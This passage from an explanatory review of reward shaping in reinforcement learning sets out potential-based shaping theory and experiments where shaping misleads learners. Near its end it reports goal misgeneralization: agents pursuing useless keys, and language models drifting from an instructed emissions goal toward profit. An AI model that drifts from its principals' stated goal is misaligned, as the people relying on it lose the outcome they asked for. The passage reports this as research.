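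The rewards failed more often when the food and water were farther apart. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had a valid reward, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Since each training run used a randomly chosen layout, a participant could easily test a faulty reward in a layout where it worked.

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good the states were. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. This participant's reward was:

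| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water, drinking forever and never eating, even though each reward value is defensible as a judgment of a single state. The agent earns 0.3 for each step that it is hungry but not thirsty. If it leaves, it may become thirsty on the way to the food, and then it loses 1 for each step it spends hungry and thirsty on the way back. In the smaller version of the grid, the food can be nine steps away, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty.

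Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet the reward that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when the food and water are in opposite corners. The participant understood the problem in principle but evidently needed to calculate the returns to avoid it.

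Trial and error is the usual way to choose rewards. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. But a reward chosen this way can end up working well only with the settings used in the trials. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents performed the real task during training. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). This may be partly because loop and detour thresholds change with γ, but the scores also reflect how quickly the agents learned.

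The study covers only one small task, so its percentages may not apply to other problems. But the mistake is easy to make, because a ranking of states by how promising they are resembles a value function more than a reward. An agent that receives the ranking as a reward collects more the longer it stays in a promising state. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards the change in potential from one state to the next.

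## Which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The loop and detour calculations require the designer to know how long the loops are and how far away the goal is. Ng, Harada and Russell looked for extra rewards that are safe without such knowledge. They proved in 1999 that a designer can add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and whatever behaviour was best before will still be best. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, even a badly chosen one. The guarantee holds because the extra rewards cancel over an episode, but for the same reason some learners get no help from them.

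### How the extra rewards cancel

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices can't affect this term, because it depends only on where the episode starts. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

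In the four-step loop from the previous section, a repeatable bonus of 1 was worth 25.4 in total. If the subgoal instead has a potential of 1 and the other squares have a potential of 0, then with γ = 0.99 the agent receives −1 for leaving the subgoal and 0.99 for returning three steps later. After discounting, the agent loses about 0.04 per lap.

Some loops earn shaping reward. If a square has a potential of −10, standing still there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, which looks like the reward for staying put that kept Pacman from finishing. Staying forever earns a total of 10 after discounting, but an agent that leaves for a goal with a potential of zero also earns 10, so it gains nothing by staying. Bahrpeyma (2026) also notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of extra rewards that change during training, that single steps in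 a loop can earn positive shaping rewards but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The guarantee depends on the γ in the formula, which is easy to leave out. A designer who uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra reward of 1 for each step it stays in a state with a potential of 100.

### The proof

The proof takes only a few lines, which Klassen sets out in his lecture. Let Q\* be the value of each action when the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, in which the average runs over possible next states:

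Q\*(s,a) = average of [r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, r + F, so Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ gives the shaped task's action values. In any state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

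Unlike the results for one-time rewards, this proof allows random outcomes. In the earlier battery example, a checkpoint bonus above 0.5 gave the robot's worse plan a higher expected total reward than the better plan. If the designer gives the checkpoint a potential instead, the robot gains it on arrival and loses it by the end of the episode, so the expected totals of the two plans stay at 0.45 and 0.60, whatever the size of the potential.

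Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of any policy. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best possible is therefore still 0.1 below it after shaping.

He also points out that setting Φ to V\*, the best achievable value, would make learning easy. In the lock with γ = 0.99, V\* is 0.83 at the start and rises to 1 at the last choice. With this potential, every correct press earns 0 and a wrong first press earns −0.83, so the agent can identify the right button from the immediate reward. A designer who knew V\* exactly would not need learning, but even a rough estimate can be a good potential.

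### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, the 1999 paper proves that without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation of the reward other than adding a potential difference or multiplying it by a positive constant may change the best policy.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B, and the extra rewards add up to 3 on the first route and 1 on the second. If the task reward is 1 higher on the second route, that route is better, but the extra rewards make the first route look better by 1. Potential differences can't reverse the ranking like this, because their total depends only on the end points and the number of steps, which are the same for both routes.

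With further assumptions about the environment, other bonuses can also be safe. The lock's checkpoint bonuses, which the agent keeps even if it fails, are not potential differences, but they are safe because the designer knows that only one path leads to the goal. Bahrpeyma warns that people sometimes take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, when it means only that no other form is safe for every possible environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all reward transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task.

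### Flags in a grid

Ng, Harada and Russell tested potentials in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and each step costs 1, without discounting. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Since a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, the researchers estimated the value of a state as

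Φ₀ = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

A square eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10. They also tried half this potential, to represent a designer whose estimate is too small.

The second is the gridworld with numbered flags from the previous section. It has four flags, and n is the number the agent has collected so far. The subgoal-based potential is

Φ₀ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip. The trip has five legs, and the formula counts the current leg as half finished. It uses no information about where the flags are. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start and rises by 10 with each flag. It reaches −5 after the last flag and 0 at the goal. Steps that don't collect a flag leave it unchanged. The potential therefore works like a one-time bonus of 10 for each flag. It can't distort the task, because every completed trip collects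 the same total of 45.

In both gridworlds, agents learned faster with shaping than without it, and closer estimates of the true values helped more. In the gridworld with flags, a more carefully tuned potential, Φ₁, did better than Φ₀.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For Q-learning, potential-based shaping is the same thing as a different set of starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. The first receives the shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experience. The first learner's update depends on the error on the left, and the second's on the error on the right:

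r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) = r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

The two sides are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. Their tables start Φ(s) apart and stay that way throughout learning. Both also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on differences between the estimates in a state. Three rules that meet this condition are always picking the action with the highest estimate, picking it except for occasional random actions, and softmax.

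This equivalence explains why two changes to the lock discussed earlier had different effects. A penalty of 1 per press made immediate failure the best policy, but starting all estimates at 1 let the agent open the lock by episode 21. By Wiewiora's theorem, the higher starting estimates are equivalent to a potential of 1 until the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, this potential adds a penalty of 0.01 for each press that continues the episode and 1 for the press that ends it. An agent that fails early receives the larger penalty sooner. The discounted total is −1 however long the episode lasts, so failing early does not reduce the total penalty.

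Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of estimates should change the starting values and leave out the shaping rewards. In large or continuous state spaces, where a table isn't practical, shaping rewards may still be useful. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The theorem also shows that a safe potential can still slow learning. Starting with value estimates that are too low can make the search for the goal exponentially long, and Wiewiora warns that potentials can do the same. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) cites a condition that avoids this problem for learners that explore by being optimistic about unfamiliar actions. These learners stay optimistic under shaping if Φ(s) is at least V\*(s) in every state.

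### The potential must be zero at the end

The cancellation leaves a term γᴺΦ(final state), which the agent can influence because its choices can affect where and when an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them from a state with zero potential are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the second ending, even though its task reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are about 110 for the first ending and 990 for the second.

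The solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero. An agent that built up a potential of 1,000 on the way to an ending then loses all of it on the last step. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward of each episode zero, but this doesn't work because the agent keeps the potential of the state just before the ending, which can also differ between endings.

The 1999 theorem doesn't include this rule. It requires only that the agent earn no shaping reward after reaching the goal, and sets no condition on the goal's own potential.

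The rule also applies when an episode ends because time runs out. The agent's state at that moment counts as final, so its potential must be zero for that step. In an episode that continues past the same state, the designer can use its ordinary potential.

With several agents, the guarantee concerns *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Grześ cites two groups that independently proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of a game. He adds that shaping can create new equilibria if the final potentials aren't zero.

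### Why the lock stays on its plateau

Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is the number of checkpoints the agent has passed in the lock, reset to zero when the episode ends. An agent that passes two checkpoints and fails at choice 12 receives extra rewards of +1, +1 and then −2. An agent that opens the lock receives +1 three times, then −3 on the last press along with the task reward of 1.

| Episode | Task reward only | Bonuses of 1 that the agent keeps | Potential-based rewards |
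|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at choice 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails at choice 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Opens the lock | 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 1 |

With potential-based rewards, each episode has exactly the same total as with the task reward alone. A policy-gradient learner that multiplies each episode's total by its score therefore makes the same updates with or without shaping, and an untrained agent still needs about a million episodes to estimate the gradient. If the starting state had a nonzero potential, every total would shift by the same constant. This wouldn't change the expected gradient, but it could make the estimates more or less noisy.

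Many policy-gradient methods credit an action only with the sum of the rewards that come after it. Shaping changes this sum by −Φ(s), which depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting such a quantity, called a *baseline*, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A baseline close to the average return from each state reduces noise. The checkpoint count is a bad baseline for an untrained agent because, after two checkpoints, almost every episode now ends with a loss of 2, which adds noise in the same way as the earlier reward of −1 for failure.

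GRPO has the same limitation if it scores each answer by its total reward. Exact potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every answer to a problem, so a group of failed answers still gives no learning signal.

A Q-learner benefits because it updates its estimate for each action from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state, rather than from the episode's total. Suppose its estimates start at zero, its step size is 1, and it always picks the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. The first time it passes choice 5, its estimate for the fifth press rises to 1. The first time it presses the wrong button at choice 6, it loses the checkpoint's potential, so its estimate for that button falls to −1. The right button's estimate is still at least 0, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

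This agent learns the first stretch in 62 episodes on average, as with ordinary bonuses. It then fails at most once on each of the remaining 15 choices, so it first opens the lock in fewer than 80 episodes on average, compared with about 220 for a Q-learner that keeps its bonuses. That Q-learner has to search each stretch at random because the bonuses it keeps don't penalise a wrong press after a checkpoint.

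Raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end of the episode would help even more. The first five choices would then also have a positive potential, so a mistake there would be penalised, and the agent would open the lock by episode 21. In theory, such a shift should not change which policy is best, because it changes every total by the same amount. But according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that shifting the potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. In the lock, the shift helps by changing which actions look worth trying before the agent has learned their values.

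*Actor-critic* methods, such as PPO, combine the two kinds of learner. The actor is a policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state under that policy. In the simplest version, the actor makes an action more likely when the signal r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive. At first the critic's estimates are all about zero, so passing the first checkpoint gives a signal of +1. But almost every episode that passes it soon loses that 1. Once the critic learns this, its estimate for the state after the checkpoint is about −1, and the signal becomes 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. The shaping reward therefore helps only if the actor learns the first five presses before the critic learns to expect the loss. The Q-learner avoids this because it takes the maximum over the available actions, so the failures of one button don't lower the estimate for the other.

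Bonuses that the agent keeps change the gradient, because episodes that pass a checkpoint then have higher totals than those that don't. These differences can also make a detour or a loop give a higher total than completing the task. A potential-based reward that is guaranteed to preserve the differences between policies also preserves the plateau for a learner that learns only from episode totals.

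### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Sometimes a designer knows which actions are promising rather than which states. The potential can then depend on the action as well, and the extra reward becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). This lowers the value of each action by its own potential, so the ranking of actions can change. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the designer gives the first a potential of 0.5 and the second 0. After shaping, they are worth 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent picks the wrong one. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back to each value before it chooses.

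A potential can also change during training, for instance as the learner's estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the extra reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential at the moment the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential at the moment it arrives in s′. The terms then still cancel from one step to the next. In addition, the final potential must be zero, or the potentials must stay bounded if the task never ends.

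Bahrpeyma describes how changing the potential during training can cause problems in deep reinforcement learning, where many algorithms store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. If a program recalculates Φ(s′) with the newest potential but keeps the old value of Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. If it recalculates both, each update uses valid potential-based rewards, but the learner's target changes whenever the potential does. The theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns from a changing target.

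### Why arbitrary advice could not be converted

Many kinds of advice are easier to express as a reward than as a potential, such as "earn 1 for moving right or down". In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such reward into a potential. Their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, learns Φ(s,a) during training as a value function whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled,

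Φ(s,a) = −advice + γΦ(s′,a′), on average, so that γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = advice

The agent then receives the original advice as a shaping reward in the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero, the agent could choose actions from its estimates without correction.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that the claim is false. The extra rewards from a given moment onward cancel except for the potential Φ at that moment. Φ starts at zero, but by then it has changed and differs between actions, so the agent has to add its current value back. Without this correction, the agent trains on the task reward plus the raw advice, which potential-based shaping was supposed to avoid.

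The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only good advice. In one, the agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice favoured moving right and down. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated this experiment and another on balancing a pole, the advice sped up learning in both. With the correction, the method keeps the best policy, but good advice no longer speeds up learning. Behboudian and colleagues proposed replacing the corrected method with one that steers the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and then gradually removes this influence.

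### Safe bonuses for exploration

Bonuses for unfamiliar states also aren't naturally potential differences. Several methods try to keep them from changing the best behaviour by subtracting them later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, for example, gives the agent its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Later rewards are discounted more, so the method has to scale up the subtraction to compensate. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, bonuses with a discounted total of 1 lead to a final penalty of about 23,000.

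Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge with the novelty bonus RND. The agent never scored a point. A more general method, which takes each bonus back after a fixed delay, worked best with a one-step delay but still scored significantly lower than RND alone.

Their own method, ADOPS, doesn't take all the bonuses back. It keeps separate estimates of the future task reward and the future bonuses, and it changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the task reward:

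- If an action is worse than the current policy's average on the task, but its bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
- If an action is at least as good as the average on the task, but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises its bonus until it no longer does.

The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, because ADOPS uses information about the particular task, namely the learner's value estimates. The guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are, because the main proof uses the true values of the current policy. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm won't settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Before the agent has found any task reward, accurate estimates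 would be the same for every action, so ADOPS would not lower any bonus.

All three versions of ADOPS tested scored significantly higher than the earlier methods with guarantees. One version also beat RND alone (p = 0.038, 20 runs of each). This is modest evidence that ADOPS improves on an ordinary novelty bonus, since it comes from one game and the best of several variants. That version introduces the corrections gradually because the value estimates are poor at first, so it gives the agent little protection early in training.

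Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues that gives a weaker guarantee for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes. If such a potential is bounded and never falls during training, it must eventually level off. From then on, the agent can gain very little from it, and the policy that is best with the extra reward comes as close as desired to the best return on the real task. One example is the number of different checkpoints the agent has ever reached, which in the lock can rise only three times in the whole of training.

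## Can an extra reward mislead learning even if the best behaviour is unchanged?

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but a learner never has the whole ranking. It compares the actions it has tried, using estimates that are wrong at first, and it trains for a limited number of steps. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore lead the same learner to different policies.

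### A wall, a line of lava and four rewards

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters for PPO. Their agents had to cross a small MiniGrid room to the opposite corner through a single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The layout changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of squares. It earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal within 324 steps, and slightly less the longer it takes.

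Only the reward differed between conditions. Some agents trained on the task reward alone. Others also received potential-based rewards, with γ = 0.99 and one of two potentials:

- straight-line: Φ = −(straight-line distance to the goal)/(the same distance from the start)
- shortest-path: Φ = −(steps to the goal along the shortest open route)/(the same number from the start)

Both potentials are −1 at the start and 0 when an episode ends in the goal or in lava. The researchers didn't reset the potential when time ran out, but after 324 steps of discounting, this changes an episode's total by only about 0.04. A fourth group received a progress-only bonus, which rewarded any rise in the straight-line potential but didn't penalize a fall.

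The study covers 160 runs of three million steps, ten for each combination of reward, room and view. The researchers fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. Their main measure is the area under the curve of success rate against training time, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that learn sooner. "Early deaths" are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava:

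| Reward on LavaCrossing | Area, 7 × 7 view | Area, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Progress-only bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one. The 0.27 difference is only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0499), but the 0.35 difference is clearer (p = 0.007). The shortest-path potential also beat the straight-line potential, by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller one. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to the area.

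With the larger view and the task reward alone, the agent was still on the near side of the lava in 88% of the episodes that timed out. The hard part was finding the opening, and the shortest-path potential rises along the way to it. But the designer needs a map of every training room to compute this potential, and could read the route off the same map.

On SimpleCrossing, agents already learned well from the task reward, so extra rewards could help little but could still do harm. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the area from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). This is fairly direct evidence that a reward with the theorem's guarantee can slow learning.

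None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned either task. The bonus uses the same distance information as the straight-line potential, but an agent can earn it repeatedly by stepping back and forth between two squares, a loop worth about 2.0 after discounting. The bonus may therefore have changed the best policy, so these runs show what can happen without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Few agents died in lava because an agent that circles in place rarely reaches it, not because they learned to be cautious.

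### Why a step into lava looks good

Early deaths rise because the final potential must be zero. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends, so a step into lava from state s earns an extra reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. Halfway across the room, this reward is 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12 under the straight-line potential.

Stepping into the lava doesn't increase the agent's total reward, because an agent that walks on to the goal from the same square collects the same 0.5 plus the task reward. But that agent receives the 0.5 in small amounts along the way, while one that steps into the lava receives it all at once.

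An accurate critic would correct for this. Its estimate for each state would be V − Φ, the value without shaping minus the potential, so the shaping would cancel out of the signal that trains the actor. But a new critic's estimates are all near zero, so at first the signal is about +0.5 for the lava and +0.12 for the step forward. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths than the shortest-path one because it also draws the agent straight to the lava instead of along it to the opening.

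Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava. Early deaths were 56.3% with the change and 53.3% without it. Judging by the formula, the change didn't help because the agent loses 0.118 when it comes close to the lava but then gains 0.118 more for stepping into it.

Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode would change the extra reward for dying halfway from +0.5 to −0.5. The researchers tried this shift only on SimpleCrossing, which has no lava, to investigate a different failure.

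### Runs that never learned

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, seven of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential learned the task almost perfectly. The other three never learned it, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out in almost every training episode. No run with the task reward alone failed in this way, but with ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22 for the area under the curve).

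One possible cause of the failures was the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. At the starting position, this reward is 0.01 per step, which adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps without discounting. In the three failed runs, the agent collected a total of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal. With discounting, however, reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth about 1.8, while waiting at the starting position for a whole episode is worth about 0.96.

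With the potential shifted up by 1, standing still brings a small penalty instead of a reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average area was 0.61, compared with 0.65 before the shift. The researchers conclude that the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. However, the shift also subtracts about 0.92 from the reward on the step into the goal, which nearly cancels the task reward of 0.94 for a 20-step success. The two new failures may therefore have had a different cause from the original three.

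Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes but did not test them. The potential depends on the agent's position in the whole room, so a critic that sees only 25 squares may be unable to learn V − Φ. Their software also rescales rewards during training, and shaping changes the scale.

### Progress measures that point the wrong way

A reward based on straight-line distance can mislead an agent even where there is no lava. Suppose a robot stands against a wall with the goal 3 metres away on the other side, and the only route around it first takes the robot 8 metres from the goal. The robot earns 1 if it ends the episode at the goal. Otherwise it loses 1 for each metre between it and the goal in a straight line.

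Reaching the goal remains the best outcome. But suppose an attempt at the way round succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot 8 metres away. Trying is better than staying at the wall only when

q − 8(1 − q) > −3, which gives q > 5/9

Until the robot can complete the route more than half the time, its failed attempts teach it to stay at the wall. With the task reward alone, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

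Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, trained PPO with this kind of distance reward in two simulated mazes. In the first, a point moves through corridors, and the agents consistently settled in a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. In the second, a four-legged "ant" has to get round a U-shaped bend, and it got stuck at the wall in every run. Two other methods used the task reward without the distance reward, one of them with an added curiosity bonus. Each found the goal of the point maze in one run out of five, which is poor but still better than PPO with the distance reward.

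Without discounting, the distance reward works like a potential of −distance that should be set to zero at the end of the episode but isn't. Setting it to zero would remove the misleading slope, but it would also bring back the plateau for a learner that uses only episode totals.

Trott and colleagues' own remedy keeps the distance reward but runs each episode twice, with the same start and goal. An attempt earns more reward if it ends far from where the other one ended, and the agent learns mainly from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. If both attempts end at the same wall, they earn less, so the agent stops favouring that wall. The method found the goal in all five runs in both mazes, but in the longest U-shaped mazes it worked well only with a carefully chosen setting for when to learn from the closer attempt.

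Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and removed the distance measure altogether. They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, selecting which networks would reproduce by one of three rules. The first favoured robots that ended close to the goal. The second, *novelty search*, favoured robots that ended far from where other robots had ended. The third selected at random. A run counted as solved if a robot reached the goal within 250,000 trials:

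| Selection rule | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

The usefulness of rewarding closeness to the goal depended on where the walls were. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness helped, although novelty search needed only a third as many trials. In the hard maze, where dead ends lead towards the goal, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random.

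Novelty search also has a weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could end somewhere new by wandering out of the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

### Settling too early

An agent can get stuck if it learns to collect a smaller reward reliably before it learns to earn a larger one. Suppose it chooses between two buttons. The first leads to a dead end where the designer, mistaking it for progress, has placed a bonus of 0.7. The second leads to a lock that opens after five correct binary choices, and opening it earns 1. Opening the lock is the best policy with or without the bonus. But an untrained agent choosing at random opens it about once in 32 attempts, so the second button is initially worth about 0.03. It becomes worth more than the first only once the agent opens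 the lock more than 70% of the time.

A policy-gradient learner responds by pressing the second button less and less. If it follows the average gradient with a step size of 1 and has not yet learned anything about the lock, it tries the second button only about 15 times in its first 10,000 episodes and about 22 times in its first million. Without the bonus, it would press both buttons equally often and open the lock after 64 episodes on average.

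A policy-gradient update makes an action more likely whenever its reward is above the baseline. If a mediocre action's reward is above the baseline, choosing it once makes the agent more likely to choose it again, and the agent collects less and less evidence about the alternatives. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this self-reinforcing choice *committal behaviour* in *Beyond variance reduction*.

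One experiment tested this on a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. This baseline has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards, which doesn't change which option is better. The learner used the natural gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. With three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended up on the option worth 0, and the highest rate came from the largest step size.

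These runs can stay stuck forever. Each wrong choice lowers the learner's preference for the right option by at least the step size α, so after n wrong choices in a row the probability of choosing the right one is at most proportional to e^(−αn). The sum of these probabilities over infinitely many choices is finite, so there is a positive chance that the learner never picks the right option again.

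Chung and colleagues' other example resembles a nearby subgoal. It has three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner initially picks the best one only about 0.6% of the time. Some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 option, even with the baseline that minimises noise in the gradient. All 15 runs moved towards the best option when the baseline was the policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that such a baseline can ensure that the natural gradient reaches the best policy.

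The ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as the policy puts more of its probability on one option. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that in this setting the method eventually reaches the best option with probability 1. But this can take a very long time, judging by the 22 attempts in a million episodes.

Early commitment also occurred in a task without walls that Trott and colleagues devised. The agent moves over a blank 13 × 13 grid and switches squares on or off to match a target pattern, and its reward depends on how many squares are wrong. If the target has ten squares switched on, switching a random square on the blank grid is right only 6% of the time. PPO agents soon learned never to switch any squares. In a similar building task in Minecraft, agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

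DQN, which keeps taking some random actions, gradually learned the grid task, although it needed a version of the reward with more frequent feedback. This agrees with a result by Chung and colleagues that, for single choices, a learner converges on the best option if it keeps trying every option often enough. The PPO agents in the MiniGrid study had no bonus for varying their choices, so early commitment may have contributed to the endless loops there too.

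### Does the agent keep pursuing subgoals it no longer needs?

In the cases so far, the agent failed to learn the task during training. An agent that has learned the task may still pursue a subgoal after it has become useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with mazes that contain keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then moved the trained PPO agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

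The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display in the corner of the screen. The researchers describe this behaviour but don't count how often it happened. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys are less sparse than chests.

An agent can therefore learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake even if its designer never rewarded that subgoal. In an actor-critic learner, the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a useful key, and this rise makes the pickup more likely in future, so it may act like a bonus for keys. An explicit bonus might strengthen the habit, but Langosco and colleagues did not train agents with one for comparison.

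Training in the original mazes gives the agent little reason to learn the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the environment and compares the true goal with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy usually leads to long detours.

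Mixing in training levels where the subgoal is useless might therefore help. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this mistake.

Later tests with language models set the subgoal by instruction rather than by reward. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told models to manage a simulated share portfolio. The main goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but the models were first to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. They had to notice when it did and switch back to minimising emissions. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted further from the original goal after a longer profit phase, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly switched back.

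*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models are better at resisting pressure to change goals, but can still drift when their context contains earlier behaviour that served another goal. In one test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers instructed it to minimise emissions for the next 10. Model families differed considerably in how well they adopted the new goal.

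## What do step and milestone rewards do to language models?

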